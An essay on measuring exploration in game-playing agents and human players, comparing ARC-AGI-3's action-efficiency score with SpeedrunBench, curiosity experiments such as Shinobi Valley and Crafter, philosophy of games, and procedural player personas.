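The Foundation acknowledges SPL as the inspiration for RHAE. The ratio h/a is SPL's ratio with actions in place of metres and a person's action count in place of the shortest path, but RHAE squares it, which makes the scoring much harsher. With a human baseline of 60, the tower visitor scores (60/80)² ≈ 0.56 instead of 0.75. The Foundation thought half marks were too generous for an agent that used twice as many actions as a person. With the square, that agent gets 25%, and one that used ten times as many actions as a person gets 1%. To save money, testers stop an agent once it has used five times the human number, by which point it could earn at most 4% for the level.

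The level scores then combine into a score for the game. Later levels weigh more, because the early ones are tutorials that an agent might pass by luck. If level l has the weight l and the agent completes the first k of n levels, the score is

E = min( (1 + … + k) / (1 + … + n), (1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + n·Sₙ) / (1 + … + n) )

with S = 0 for every level it didn't complete. The benchmark total is the average over all games. In a game of five levels, a visit to the tower costs an agent that otherwise matches the human baseline about 3 percentage points in the first level and 15 in the last. The first term in E is a cap that prevents fast play from making up for unfinished levels. An agent that completes four levels out of five can score at most 10/15, or 67%.

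The paper is inconsistent about the other cap, on level scores. Its formula limits the ratio to 1.15 and then squares it, so a level score can reach 1.3225, or about 132%, but the accompanying text gives the range as 0% to 115%. *Explore Before You Solve* (Liew, 2026), an independent researcher's analysis of the benchmark, follows the formula.

The difference between the formula and the text can change a result. Suppose an agent earns the maximum on the first four levels and visits the tower in the fifth. Under the formula, its weighted average is 107%, which the cap on the game reduces to 100%, but under the text it gets 95%. On both readings, an agent can get a perfect score without matching people on every level, because enough speed on other levels makes up for a small detour in an early one.

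### Paying to explore

Because ARC-AGI-3 never states the goal, the agent has to use actions to find it, and those actions count toward its score. The people who set the human baseline had to explore too, which makes the comparison fairer. The Foundation also estimates the fewest actions each level takes once a player fully understands it, and attributes the gap between that figure and the best first attempts to exploration. An agent loses points only if it takes more actions in total, including exploration, than the human baseline.

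The table shows how much this matters on the level with the blocked road. It compares the agent that climbs the tower to look with the agent that guesses, whose results are averaged over lucky and unlucky guesses. The RHAE figures apply the formula to this level alone.

| Score | Climbs | Guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Step penalty of 0.01, with 1 for arriving | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| SPL, with the shortest path (60) as reference | 0.75 | 0.75 |
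| SPL, with a searcher's path (80) as reference | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| RHAE, human baseline of 60 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| RHAE, human baseline of 80 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

If the baseline were 60, squaring would make guessing the better policy, because a lucky run gets full marks and an unlucky one loses few further points. If people climbed to look, the baseline would be 80 and climbing would be better. The human baseline therefore allows for exploration that people found useful, but not for a visit made for the view, unless the people tested made such visits too. They had a reason not to, since they received $5 for each game they solved, on top of a fixed fee for a 90-minute session.

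Liew analyses this trade-off in terms of speed and depth. Speed is the expected value of 1/n, where n is the number of actions, and depth is the average amount of uncertainty that each exploratory action removes. Agents on the frontier can't gain speed without giving up depth, and Liew argues that the square in RHAE penalizes agents that fall short of it. The argument assumes that the frontier is convex, which Liew proves only for one class of games. It also overstates how much RHAE rewards depth. For a given level and baseline, RHAE depends only on the number of actions, so information raises the score only if it saves actions.

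Liew's experiment is too small to settle much. An agent built on a very small language model could take a fixed number of exploratory actions in each of five public games before it made a plan. It solved two games with one exploratory action, one with three, and two with five. It solved none without exploring because the planner was designed not to act without a hypothesis, though a slightly larger model solved one game without exploring. The scores imply that every solved game earned the maximum of 1.3225, so the agent comfortably beat the human baseline each time it won. In one game its first exploratory click seems to have won, which looks more like luck or a bug than efficient exploration.

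Liew also reports that crude strategies, such as repeating a single action, work on all 25 public games, and concludes that only the private games test exploration. The Foundation's checks required random play to fail on every level after the first, so it is unclear how much of a game Liew counts as solved. The Foundation keeps results from the public games off its official leaderboard.

### From under 1% to 100%

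When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best model on the official leaderboard was Claude Opus 4.6, with 0.50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.40%, GPT 5.4 scored 0.20% and Grok-4.20 scored 0.10%. In the standard setup, the model receives a short general prompt and no tools or supporting software made for the games.

Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on it. On a different setup adapted for OpenAI's models, Astra became the first model to score 100%, according to ARC Prize, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

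The setup can greatly change a score. In the Foundation's early tests, Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of one game without supporting software and 97.1% with software that researchers at Duke University wrote. On another game, it scored 0% either way. The standard figures are therefore the ones to compare with those from March.

An agent would score 79% if it finished every level with about 12% more actions than the human baseline, though it could also reach that score by matching people on most levels and failing others. The tower visitor uses 33% more actions. A model that scores 79% must be able to explore an unfamiliar game in close to the number of actions a person needs, at least when exploring helps it win.

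### SpeedrunBench and the case for scoring speed

*SpeedrunBench* (Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, October 2026) compares agents with the world's fastest human players. It covers nine games, including Super Mario Brothers, Mario Kart 64, Pokémon Blue/Red and Civilization I. It reports the agent's time as a percentage of the verified record set by speedrunners, who compete to finish a game in the least time. If the record on the invented map were 60 steps, the tower visitor would score 133%.

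In the online setting, the agent watches the screen and chooses its next inputs as the game runs. In the two offline settings, it writes out the inputs for a whole run, replays them, learns how far it got and edits them, usually for 200 turns. The offline settings differ in whether the agent starts from nothing or from a slow run that already reaches the goal.

Three agents playing Pokémon online reached the first gym badge. Claude Opus 5 was the fastest at 160,021 frames, followed by GPT-5.6-sol at 283,474 and Grok 4.6 at 477,140. The human record is about 40,435 frames, so the fastest agent took about four times as long and the slowest nearly twelve times. Fujinuma and colleagues use these runs to argue for scoring speed, because a test that only measured completion would have rated all three agents equal. They add that such a benchmark is hard to saturate, since somebody can almost always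 find a faster run.

The offline results show that exploring too little can also make an agent slower. On a level of the open-source platform game SuperTux, seven models started from a working run of 9,498 frames, and none got below 8,412. Five of six models that started without a run found ones of roughly 1,900 to 2,400 frames. The working run apparently kept the agents close to a slow route. When agents could try up to 200 candidate runs per turn, the best agent moved away from that route and came within 7% of the human record.

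The ARC Prize Foundation's main argument for counting actions is that it penalises brute force. Brute force did well in the foundation's 2025 preview of ARC-AGI-3, which ranked agents by the number of levels they completed and used actions only to break ties. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes the program that came third, which learned nothing and worked systematically through actions it had not yet tried. The rules allowed it up to 96,000 steps per game. Under RHAE, a search that needed 6,000 actions where a person needed 60 would score 0.01%.

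This argument holds only if the score includes the actions spent on searching. SpeedrunBench counts the frames in the finished run but not the attempts that led to it. Brute force is a legitimate way to look for a record, and one agent used it to come within 3% of the record for a level of Super Mario Land, making 220,000 attempts over about 114 hours.

The Foundation's other main argument is that people and programs can be compared by counting actions, since both take them. That works if the people and the programs had the same goal. People paid to solve puzzles and speedrunners chasing a record are a fair comparison for an agent built to finish quickly. But neither group shows how many steps an ordinary player would take through a level with a tower in it, and an agent that matched them perfectly could still move quite differently from that player.

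Benchmarks can also measure things other than speed. Fujinuma and colleagues point to two Minecraft projects, MineDojo and Voyager, that score an agent by the items it obtains and the skills it learns. Anderson and colleagues, in the paper that introduced SPL, suggested making exploration a separate task, in which an agent has a limited path length in an unknown place and is scored on the fraction it covers. A coverage score would give the agent credit for seeing the tower, but no more than for an equally large patch of empty field.

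## What human players do with optional attractions

Speedrunners and people paid to solve puzzles have good reasons to skip optional attractions such as a ruined tower. Ordinary players are often under less pressure, and level designers work to tempt them off the direct route.

### How designers draw players off the route

At a Japanese developers' conference in 2017, Nintendo explained how it had done this in The Legend of Zelda: Breath of the Wild, an adventure game set in a large open landscape. According to Game Developer, the speakers were the game's director, Hidemaro Fujibayashi, and its senior lead artist, Makoto Yonezu. The English accounts are second-hand. *An inline image version of Matt Walker's translation of CEDEC 2017 talks* summarises Japanese press reports, and GMTK's *How Nintendo Solved Zelda's Open World Problem* retells the same talk.

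Nintendo's first layout centered on about 15 very tall towers, and climbing one revealed part of the map. The designers placed events along the routes between them. According to GMTK, about 80% of playtesters went from tower to tower and complained of being led, while the other 20% wandered about and found little of interest, and Nintendo wanted neither outcome.

The developers called their solution "gravity". They added many smaller attractions, which differed in visibility and importance, so that players would head in different directions and get sidetracked. They also shaped much of the terrain as triangles. A player who reaches a triangular hill must go over it or around it, and either way gradually sees what is behind it. According to Walker, the largest triangles served as landmarks, the medium-sized ones blocked the view, and the smallest varied the rhythm of play. In one example from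 the talk, a hill hid a bridge-like structure, which hid a tower. Maps of the playtesters' movements showed that they spread out much more evenly after the change. GMTK adds that almost all of them still reached the key locations.

Many of these attractions were also useful. Shrines let players increase their health or stamina, and enemy camps held weapons. Nintendo removed the simple healing items of earlier games so that players would have to go into forests to gather mushrooms or hunt. A player who leaves the road for a shrine may be doing so to strengthen their character and make the game easier later. The movement maps can't show how many players would have made the same detour without a reward.

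### Four patterns for arousing curiosity

*Exploration through video games*, a doctoral thesis by Gómez Maureira (2023), describes five "design patterns" for getting players to explore a space. A design pattern is a creative decision that designers can repeat to get a predictable result. The idea comes from architecture. *A Pattern Language*, a 1977 book on buildings and towns, includes a pattern named "High Places", which suggests that people have a basic instinct to climb up somewhere and survey their world. It recommends that towns build occasional towers and make people climb them on foot. The ruined tower on the invented map is a clear example of the "High Places" pattern.

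Researchers built a game called Shinobi Valley to test four of the five patterns. They left out foraging for useful objects because they wanted to study the landscape without anything to collect. The table gives the share of players who visited each place during the session.

| Pattern | Example from a published game | Places in Shinobi Valley |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme points, which are hard to reach | The ocean depths in Subnautica | Three mountains with winding trails (48%, 44%, 31%) |
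| Visual obstructions, which hide what is behind or inside them | The dark catacombs in Elden Ring | A patch of fog (49%) and two dense forests (20%, 18%) |
| Out-of-place elements, which don't fit their surroundings | Three matching trees in Breath of the Wild, one with an extra apple | Two groups of stacked stones (45%, 43%) and a stone spiral (46%) |
| Spatial connections, where a place looks reachable but the way there is unclear | Locked gates in Dark Souls that players can see through | Two caves (29%, 24%) and a path to a plateau (29%) |

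Each optional attraction drew fewer than half of the players, so an agent that climbed every tower would differ from them as much as an agent that climbed none.

### The Shinobi Valley experiment

Gómez-Maureira, Kniestedt and colleagues report the experiment in *Level Design Patterns That Invoke Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (2021). The player controls a ninja monkey in a valley about 256 metres square. An S-shaped path leads to the monkey's master at the far end. There are no enemies, and the attractions contain nothing to find. When the player arrives, the master is meditating and asks the player to come back later. The wait lasts five minutes, or two and a half for anyone who has already played for more than ten. Then the two meditate together and the game ends.

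Of the 389 people who took part, 266 finished. The group dropped incomplete records and the fastest survey-takers, which left 254. Each person played one version of the game, and the versions differed in four ways:

- 184 people played with the attractions and 70 without them.
- 130 were given a goal and 124 were not.
- 130 saw a valley like the Japanese countryside and 124 saw an alien planet.
- 162 were sure of receiving €3, and the other 92 could only enter a draw for three €20 vouchers.

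Software assigned the first three at random, but payment depended on where the researchers had recruited the participant. People from the crowd-work sites Mechanical Turk and Prolific received the €3, while those who came through social media, acquaintances or a survey exchange got the draw. Any difference between the two payment groups could therefore come from the kind of people in them.

Players in the goal version read that they were on a journey to meet their master, who was waiting at the end of the path. The camera then showed them three views along the path, nine signposts pointed the way, and a last message read "Now go! Your master awaits." The other players read only "You can now control your character." Gómez Maureira describes this version as having an implicit goal, because a path implies a destination. The camera views included glimpses of the attractions, so players in the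 goal version had seen some of them before setting off.

The game recorded each player's position and camera angle five times a second. From this the researchers worked out how far players strayed from the path and how widely they spread over the map. They counted a visit when a player spent at least a second within about eight metres of an attraction. Every few minutes, a pop-up prompted players to describe their emotional state in one word and rate how curious they felt. After the game, players filled in questionnaires about their enjoyment and their curiosity as a personality trait.

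### What a stated goal did

The group reports its comparisons as Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the data are if there is an effect than if there is none. It treats anything above 3 as moderate evidence for an effect and anything below a third as moderate evidence against one. The table gives the results for the walk to the master, before the wait began.

| Measure | Bayes factor for the goal | Bayes factor for the attractions |
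|---|---|---|
| Spread of movement over the map | over 1,000 | over 10 |
| Average distance from the path | over 1,000 | over 100 |
| Time taken to reach the master | over 1,000 | over 3 |
| Average distance from the master | over 10 | over 3 |

The attractions made people explore more, and the goal made them explore less. In every row, the evidence for the goal's effect is at least as strong as the evidence for the attractions' effect. But a Bayes factor measures the strength of evidence, not the size of an effect, and the researchers don't state by how many metres or minutes the goal reduced exploration. They do report that the attractions made much less difference to people who had a goal. That finding is less secure because it depends on comparing small groups. The sixteen combinations of conditions averaged 16 people each, and the smallest had five.

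During the wait the effect reversed, and people given a goal explored more than people without one. The researchers suggest that players without a goal had already looked around, while those with one now felt free to. A step penalty would produce a similar pattern, because a detour on the way to the master delayed the player's arrival, while exploring during the wait delayed nothing.

Boredom is another explanation. Players most often chose the word "curious" to describe their state before the wait (12.6% of answers) and "bored" during it (24.4%). When asked why they had left the path, 61 of the 130 people with a goal mentioned passing the time, compared with 19 of the 124 without one.

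Another possible explanation for the first-phase results is that people who received no goal wandered to find out what they were supposed to do, which would make their exploration instrumental. Gómez-Maureira and colleagues accept that this probably explains some of the wandering, but argue that somebody looking only for a purpose would have stayed on the path, the most obvious clue to one. Because the attractions drew people off the path, they conclude that something else must also have motivated them. This is reasonable, but people could also have taken a strange pile of stones for a clue.

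They also doubt that a goal always has this effect. People in a study expect instructions and may follow them to complete the study properly. At home, a player with a quest may well drop it and wander off.

### Payment and the null results

Payment also seemed to reduce visits to attractions. On the way to the master, people with both a goal and guaranteed payment visited hardly any, and people with neither visited the most. The Bayes factor for payment's effect on the number of visits was over 1,000. If the payment caused this, rather than the difference in how the groups were recruited, human baselines from paid testers, such as the one for ARC-AGI-3, will contain less wandering than ordinary play.

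The visual setting made almost no difference. Players' scores on the personality questionnaire did not correlate with how much they explored, although the researchers had expected more curious people to explore more. The one exception was a link between thrill-seeking and variation in how players turned the camera. Enjoyment scores differed little or not at all between the conditions, which the researchers attribute to the annoying wait at the end.

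The players' ratings of their own curiosity during the game did not correlate with their visits to the attractions either. This is a problem for a study of "curiosity-driven" exploration, but the pop-ups that collected the ratings came at fixed times and could easily have missed a brief moment of curiosity at the mouth of a cave. In the final survey, 142 of the 254 participants said they had left the path to explore.

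Players' behavior at the attractions hints at their motives. They stayed longest on the mountains. Visitors to the most popular mountain spent about 7% of their session there, or about 45 seconds in a session of average length. Players who explored the mountains more also turned the camera more, which could mean they were enjoying the view or looking for the way ahead. They spent less time at the stones but moved around them a good deal, as if examining them from several sides.

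Many players seem to have expected to find something, and 60 remarked on the lack of things to interact with. The researchers argue that the attractions raised players' expectations, and conclude that a place that looks interesting should respond to the player who goes there. As evidence, they say that people who played with the attractions were more likely to mention the lack of interaction. The counts don't support this, since 43 of the 184 people with the attractions mentioned it (about 23%), as did 17 of the 70 without them (about 24%). Complaints that the game gave no reward for exploring fit the argument better, with 11 from people who had the attractions and 1 from people who didn't, but these numbers are small.

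A player who walks to a stone stack hoping for a hidden item is exploring instrumentally, even if there is no item. The researchers suspect that some players stopped bothering with the caves once they realised the game offered no rewards. If so, curiosity about the caves themselves wasn't enough to keep those players visiting them. A follow-up study could usefully tell people in advance that the attractions are empty and see who still goes.

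### Three measures of exploration

Psychologists and AI researchers have tried to describe what explorers seek with formulas that can apply to any game. In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) tested three of these formulas on people playing Crafter, a simplified, two-dimensional relative of Minecraft. Players gather wood and stone, make tools, find food and fight off monsters. When they die, the game restarts on a new map.

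Twenty-four adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12 played for up to 20 minutes. They watched a short video about the buttons, but nobody gave them a goal and the screen showed no score. The researchers recorded every action and the complete state of the game world at each step. They measured progress by counting the achievements each player unlocked, such as making a particular tool. They also measured how much of the map each player covered.

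The first formula is for entropy, which measures the variety of a player's experience. If p(s) is the share of the record that the player spent in state s, then

H = −Σ p(s) log p(s)

A player who stays in one state has an entropy of 0. A player who splits their time equally among four states has an entropy of log 4, and one who spends nearly all of it in one of the four has a much lower entropy.

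Information gain measures how much a player learns. The researchers approximated it by counting. If a player has tried action a in state s a total of N times, the information gathered about that pair is

log(1 + N)

The first try adds log 2, or about 0.69, and the tenth adds only about 0.10. The group divided a player's total gain in an episode by the number of actions, so the result doesn't grow just because somebody plays for longer.

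Empowerment measures how much control a player has over what happens next. For a state s it is

E(s) = max I(S′; A | s)

where A is the action and S′ the state that follows. I is their mutual information, meaning how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the result. The maximum is over all the ways of distributing choices among the actions. If four actions reliably produce four different results, E(s) is log 4. If every action leads to the same result, it is 0. The researchers estimated the probabilities from what each player had experienced and added up E(s) over all states.

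These numbers depend heavily on what counts as a state. A state consisted of the kind of object in front of the player, the contents of the inventory and any recent improvement in health, food, water or energy. The researchers excluded movements and kept only attempts to affect the world, such as cutting a tree, so walking to the top of a tower would not by itself add to any of the three measures. The measures describe how players explore ways to affect the world, which is only part of what players do in a landscape.

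### What tracked progress in Crafter

Among both adults and children, players with higher entropy and higher empowerment unlocked more achievements. Information gain showed no such relation. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that a player can gain plenty of information by trying every button in every situation, even though most of the buttons do nothing.

Over a session, people's entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, their empowerment rose steadily, and their information gain per episode fell as they used up the easy discoveries. The researchers infer that variety may be the better guide early on, and control later.

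They also trained agents in the game, two on curiosity rewards and one on a reward for achievements and staying healthy. Adults did better than both curious agents on every measure of exploration. The agent trained on achievements beat the curious ones on most measures and roughly matched the adults in achievements per episode, which was close to what it was rewarded for. The agents needed more than 100 times as much play as people to reach similar performance. Most of the people had played video games before, and many had played Minecraft, so they probably already knew that trees give wood.

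The measures correlate with progress partly because of how they are defined. A player who makes a pickaxe unlocks an achievement and adds a new item to the inventory, which creates a new state and tends to raise entropy. Empowerment is a sum over states, so it tends to rise as well. Players could also quit early, and those who played longer had more time to unlock achievements and see new states. A player who only wanted to make better tools would therefore score highly on entropy and empowerment without caring about variety or control.

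Some of the children did voice aims of this kind. The researchers transcribed what players said to themselves and used a language model to pick out the remarks that expressed a goal, such as "I need meat!" About 21% of the children's remarks expressed a goal, compared with 10% of the adults'. Among the ten children who talked enough to analyse, those who voiced goals more often also unlocked more achievements per episode, with a correlation of 0.8. The researchers call this evidence preliminary. People who receive no goal may set their own, so some of what looks like free exploration may be an attempt to reach one.

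### An earlier comparison with human play

In an earlier study, *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020) used the same three ideas to ask which agents behave most like people. They recorded seven agents in three Atari games (Breakout, Seaquest and Montezuma's Revenge) and five of them in a Minecraft wood-chopping task. This gave 26 pairings of an agent with a game, described in the paper's introduction as "26 agents". One agent did nothing, one acted at random and one learned from the task reward alone. The other four used two curiosity methods, each with and without the task reward.

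To compare an agent with people, the researchers shrank every screen image to 8 by 8 pixels with four levels of brightness. They then took the number of distinct images that both the agent and the human players had seen, and divided it by the number that either had seen. Over all 26 pairings, four quantities correlated with this similarity score as follows:

| Quantity | Correlation with similarity to human play |
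|---|---|
| Entropy of the images seen | 0.89 |
| Information gain | 0.79 |
| Task reward | 0.67 |
| Empowerment | 0.66 |

Entropy and information gain did better than the task reward, and empowerment did about as well as it. According to the paper's discussion section, all three beat the task reward, but that is true only on a second similarity measure in the appendix, where the task reward's correlation drops to 0.26 and the other three range from 0.66 to 0.77.

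The result for information gain also depends on the formula. The main version ignores repeated observations of the same event. When the researchers counted the repeats in the same formula, the correlation fell from 0.79 to −0.36. A different formula, based on the logarithm of the counts, gave 0.84. Anyone claiming that people do or don't seek information should therefore specify the formula.

In Minecraft, which offers more freedom to wander than the Atari games, task reward correlated slightly more strongly with similarity to human play than entropy did (0.96 against 0.89). This comparison is based on five agents, and none of the correlations within a single game is statistically significant. The agent that did nothing came last or nearly last on every measure, which tends to raise all the correlations.

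The overlap between the agents and the human players was low, at most about 3.5% of the images in any game, partly because the agents' recordings were far longer. Matusch and colleagues also didn't know what instructions the human players had received. If the players had been told to chop wood, it would be unsurprising that their play resembled that of agents that chopped wood.

The study recommends using entropy and similar objectives, rather than task rewards, to build agents that behave like people. That may be good practical advice, but it doesn't show that people seek entropy. An agent that gets far into a game and a competent person will both see many different screens, whatever their goals.

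### From behavior to motive

To find out whether players pursue one of these quantities, an experimenter would have to make it conflict with their other aims. For example, players could choose between two paths of equal length, one to an unfamiliar place with nothing useful in it and the other to a familiar place with something useful. The Crafter and Atari studies only observed what happened. Shinobi Valley comes closer because the researchers assigned the attractions and the goal at random, so it shows that both changed what people did. But it can't separate interest in the places themselves from hope of a reward, because players couldn't know the places were empty until they visited them.

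The setting also makes the percentages for the mountains a poor guide to how many people would climb a tower in a game they had bought. A session of Shinobi Valley lasted about ten minutes on average, and the participants knew that it was for research. They rated their enjoyment at 3.7 on a scale from 1 to 7. Guaranteed pay and the wish to follow instructions probably reduced wandering, while the forced wait increased it. The Crafter players had 20 minutes at most, at a museum or on a university campus. Somebody playing at home has chosen the game, may play it for dozens of hours and learns over time whether its side paths are worth following.

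## Whether the goal of a game is the player's objective

Even a player who stays on the road may have little interest in being at the gate. If the invented level had a menu option that moved the character there instantly, using it would leave nothing to play. A step penalty rewards an agent for arriving sooner, but a player who turns down that option must want something besides being at the gate.

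### Unnecessary obstacles

The philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles" (*The Elements of Sport*, 1973). His full definition has four elements: a goal that can be described without mentioning the game, such as crossing a finish line; the means that the rules permit; rules that forbid more efficient means; and the players' acceptance of those rules just because they make the activity possible. A runner could safely reach the finish line sooner by cutting across the infield, but stays on the track only because the rules require it.

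Suits illustrates this with a conversation between two travellers. Smith wants to get from A to C to hear a concert and is annoyed by a rule against passing through B, which is on the fastest route. Jones is also going to C but wants to keep the rule, because Jones is in a race to get from A to C without going through B.

The argument has two premises. Someone who only wants to reach a certain state will take the most efficient way there, unless it has some other drawback. Players turn down more efficient ways to reach the goal when the only drawback is that taking them would end the game. So players want something besides reaching that state.

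This seems right, but it helps little with the case of the ruined tower, because the rules of a game exclude the menu option but not the direct road. Suits (1967), in *What Is a Game?*, had already made this point about golf. Nobody who merely wanted a ball in a hole would stand several hundred yards away and hit it with a stick. But once golfers have accepted the rules, they try to use as few strokes as possible. Playing sloppily would not make golf any more of a game, because the inefficiency comes from the rules. On the invented level the rules are part of the program, and the agent can't walk through walls any more than a player can. An agent trained with a step penalty therefore plays much as Suits's golfer does.

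A player could add a rule, though. Suits mentions people who create a game by deliberately leaving home late so that they have to race for the bus. Somebody who decides to enter the gate only after climbing the tower also creates a game, and the most efficient way to play it takes 80 steps.

### Playing to win and playing for the struggle

One reply to Suits is that the player's objective is to win, which means reaching the goal within the rules. In *Games and the Art of Agency*, Nguyen (2019) argues that even winning is often not what players ultimately want. He distinguishes "achievement play", in which a person wants to win for its own sake or for something that follows from it, such as money, from "striving play", in which a person takes on the goal of winning for the sake of the struggle. The same person can do both, for example by playing poker for money and for fun.

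Nguyen's evidence is that people sometimes avoid getting better at winning. Nguyen plays racquetball with a spouse of about equal ability, for health and enjoyment. If a professional offered free lessons to Nguyen alone, an achievement player in Nguyen's place should accept, but Nguyen could reasonably refuse because the lessons would spoil the games. Nguyen also discusses Twister, in which players try to keep their balance but have the most fun when everybody falls over. The fall is funny only if they were really trying to stay up.

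Some people do play only to win, and Nguyen gives Olympic athletes who compete for honor as an example. The philosopher Thomas Hurka argues that the main value of games in general lies in achieving something difficult, so a harder game makes for a better win. Nguyen replies in *Defending Games* that achievement can't explain all the ways people play. For example, an easy game may be worth playing for the feeling of power it gives. Hurka's view wouldn't support a step penalty in any case, since the quickest route through a level may also be the easiest.

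A bigger problem with explaining detours by striving is that fully absorbed striving players should behave exactly like people who only want to win. The philosopher Stephanie Patridge pointed this out, and Nguyen (2021) agrees in *The opacity of play*. The two kinds of player differ outside the game, as when a successful athlete quits a sport because it is no longer enjoyable. A speed-trained agent could therefore take the same steps to the gate as an absorbed striving player.

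But many players are only partly absorbed. In casual board games, Nguyen usually ignores a beginner's disastrous opening mistake, because exploiting it would ruin the beginner's evening. Nguyen suggests that such players "flicker". They concentrate on winning, step back now and then to check whether the game is serving its larger purpose, change how they play if it isn't, and then concentrate again. Someone playing a level alone might similarly hurry towards the gate, realise that the level is nearly over and turn back to the tower. A step penalty would describe this player's objective well only while they were hurrying.

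Nguyen's account fits contests better than open-world games. In the 2019 paper, Nguyen says it would be very odd for players to delay a victory within reach so that they could keep struggling. A friend's ten-year-old son did this at Monopoly, giving his father free cash in order to bankrupt him again. The story is funny because the gift undermines the contest. In Breath of the Wild, whose designers worked hard to get players sidetracked, putting off the ending is ordinary.

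### Exploring without a struggle

Climbing an empty tower for the view may involve no struggle. Nguyen accepts that Suits's definition leaves out some kinds of play and cites The Stanley Parable, a narrative computer game that seems to have no obstacles. In *The Forms and Fluidity of Game Play*, Nguyen treats make-believe as a separate form of play, in which people use objects as props for their imagination. The player chooses the form, so one person may treat Grand Theft Auto as role-play, another as a competition for points, and a third as a mixture of the two.

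Suits resisted this division. He argued that children playing cops and robbers are striving to keep a story going for as long as possible, much as two people might try to prolong a table-tennis rally. Describing sightseeing the same way, as an attempt to see as much as possible before the level ends, would turn the tower into one more target. Somebody who is just curious about what is up there needn't be trying to collect views, and isn't quite playing make-believe either.

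The argument therefore supports only the conclusion that the stated goal of a game does not determine what a player wants from it. It does not show whether any particular player wants to explore.

### Speedrunners

Speedrunners fit Suits's definition rather well, though they look like a counterexample because they want to reach the end as fast as they can. Fujinuma and colleagues describe players competing under agreed criteria, such as whether they may use glitches. Someone who uses a forbidden glitch may reach the end sooner, but the run doesn't count. Whether a speedrunner wants the record for its own sake or enjoys the chase, a valid run is better if it is faster, so time to goal is the right objective for the run.

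However, it does not fully describe what the speedrunner does. Fujinuma and colleagues say that speedrunners come to understand a game's mechanics more completely than its developers and find strategies the designers never anticipated. One speedrunner discovered a glitch in Super Mario Brothers 40 years after the game's release. Some developers have removed such exploits, while others have deliberately kept them or consulted speedrunners while making a game.

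Suppose a speedrunner spends weeks climbing the tower from every side, looking for a way to jump from its roof over a wall. If the jump works and cuts the route to 50 steps, the record will be 50, however many climbs it took to find the jump. If it doesn't, the speedrunner will take the road in 60 steps, and the record will be the same as if nobody had climbed the tower.

Speedrunners do most of this exploration to finish faster, though some no doubt enjoy it for its own sake. It resembles an agent's exploration during training, which also disappears from the finished policy. A developer who studied only record runs would conclude that these players have no interest in towers, even though they may know this tower better than anyone.

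### A utility function for each type of player

Procedural personas formally represent players who want different things. Each persona is an agent that stands for an imagined type of player and has its own utility function, a formula that scores outcomes by that player's standards. In *Automated Playtesting with Procedural Personas through MCTS with Evolved Heuristics*, Holmgård, Green and colleagues (2018) built four personas for MiniDungeons 2, a turn-based game in which a hero crosses a dungeon of 10 by 20 tiles containing monsters, treasures and healing potions.

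- Runner: U = PE − 0.01 · ST
- Monster Killer: U = 0.7 · MS + 0.3 · PE
- Treasure Collector: U = 0.7 · TO + 0.3 · PE
- Completionist: U = 0.7 · IC + 0.3 · PE

PE is the hero's closeness to the exit, and ST is the number of steps taken. MS is the share of the level's monsters the hero has killed, and TO is the share of its treasures the hero has opened. IC is the share of all killable and collectible things that the hero has killed or collected. Each function subtracts 5 if the hero is dead.

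To apply these to the invented map, we assume that PE is 1 at the gate, the tower holds one of the level's five treasures, and the level contains 20 objects. If the hero meets nothing else on either route, the scores are as follows.

| Persona | Direct route | Route by way of the tower |
|---|---|---|
| Runner | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Monster Killer | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Treasure Collector | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Completionist | 0.30 | 0.335 |

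The Runner's scores equal the returns under the speed reward for the Ninja Theory game, and it skips the tower. The Monster Killer has no reason to prefer either route. The other two climb the tower. Their functions don't penalize steps, so they would still prefer it if the detour took 2,000 steps, though few real collectors would be that patient. If the tower were empty, none of the four would have a reason to visit it.

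### The same dungeon under each persona

The personas choose their moves by Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out sequences of moves in a copy of the game and looks further into the promising ones. After each sequence, the program plays ten random moves and scores the result with the persona's utility function. Holmgård and colleagues also used simulated evolution to find each persona a formula for deciding which sequences to examine next. They ran every persona 50 times on each of 11 maps, with these average results:

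| Persona | Monsters killed | Treasures collected | All objects | Runs that reached the exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runner | 46% | 10% | 25% | 100% |
| Monster Killer | 67% | 7% | 33% | 73% |
| Treasure Collector | 59% | 35% | 41% | 54% |
| Completionist | 66% | 10% | 34% | 100% |

The Treasure Collector took far more treasure than the others but often ran out of computing time before it reached the exit. Giving an agent a player's preferences does not guarantee that it will act on them well. The Completionist did badly by its own standard, since the Treasure Collector interacted with more objects. According to the researchers, this happened because a map holds around 20 objects but only five to eight treasures, so each object adds less to the Completionist's score than moving towards the exit does. The formula that evolved for the Completionist even discouraged it from opening treasure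 chests.

The layout of a level also determines how much the preferences matter. On map 6, the Runner and the Completionist both took roughly the shortest path to the exit, while the Monster Killer and the Treasure Collector roamed until they got stuck and never finished. Only the Treasure Collector picked up two unguarded treasures right beside the entrance. On map 8, all four personas reached the exit every time and collected the one treasure they had to pass, so a designer who tested only that map might conclude that players are much alike. The Runner still needed fewer actions than the Treasure Collector, averaging 8 compared with 11.6.

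An earlier version of the personas shows that too high a penalty for time can keep an agent from reaching the goal at all. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Persona Based Player Modeling* (Holmgård, Liapis and colleagues, 2015) included two personas that differed only in the penalty for each turn, which was 0.01 for Exit and 0.02 for the Runner. Exit completed between 15% and 39% of the levels, depending on its computing time, while the Runner seldom completed any. The Runner picked up almost no potions, which Exit seems to have used to survive. All the personas searched rather poorly, so a better planner might have coped with the higher penalty.

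The personas also take direct routes to their targets. *Persona-driven Dominant/Submissive Map (PDSM) Generation for Tutorials* (2022) describes simpler versions of them, in which the Treasure Collector takes the shortest path to the nearest treasure, then to the next, and finally to the exit. It makes detours for treasure that a runner would not.

### Comparing personas with people

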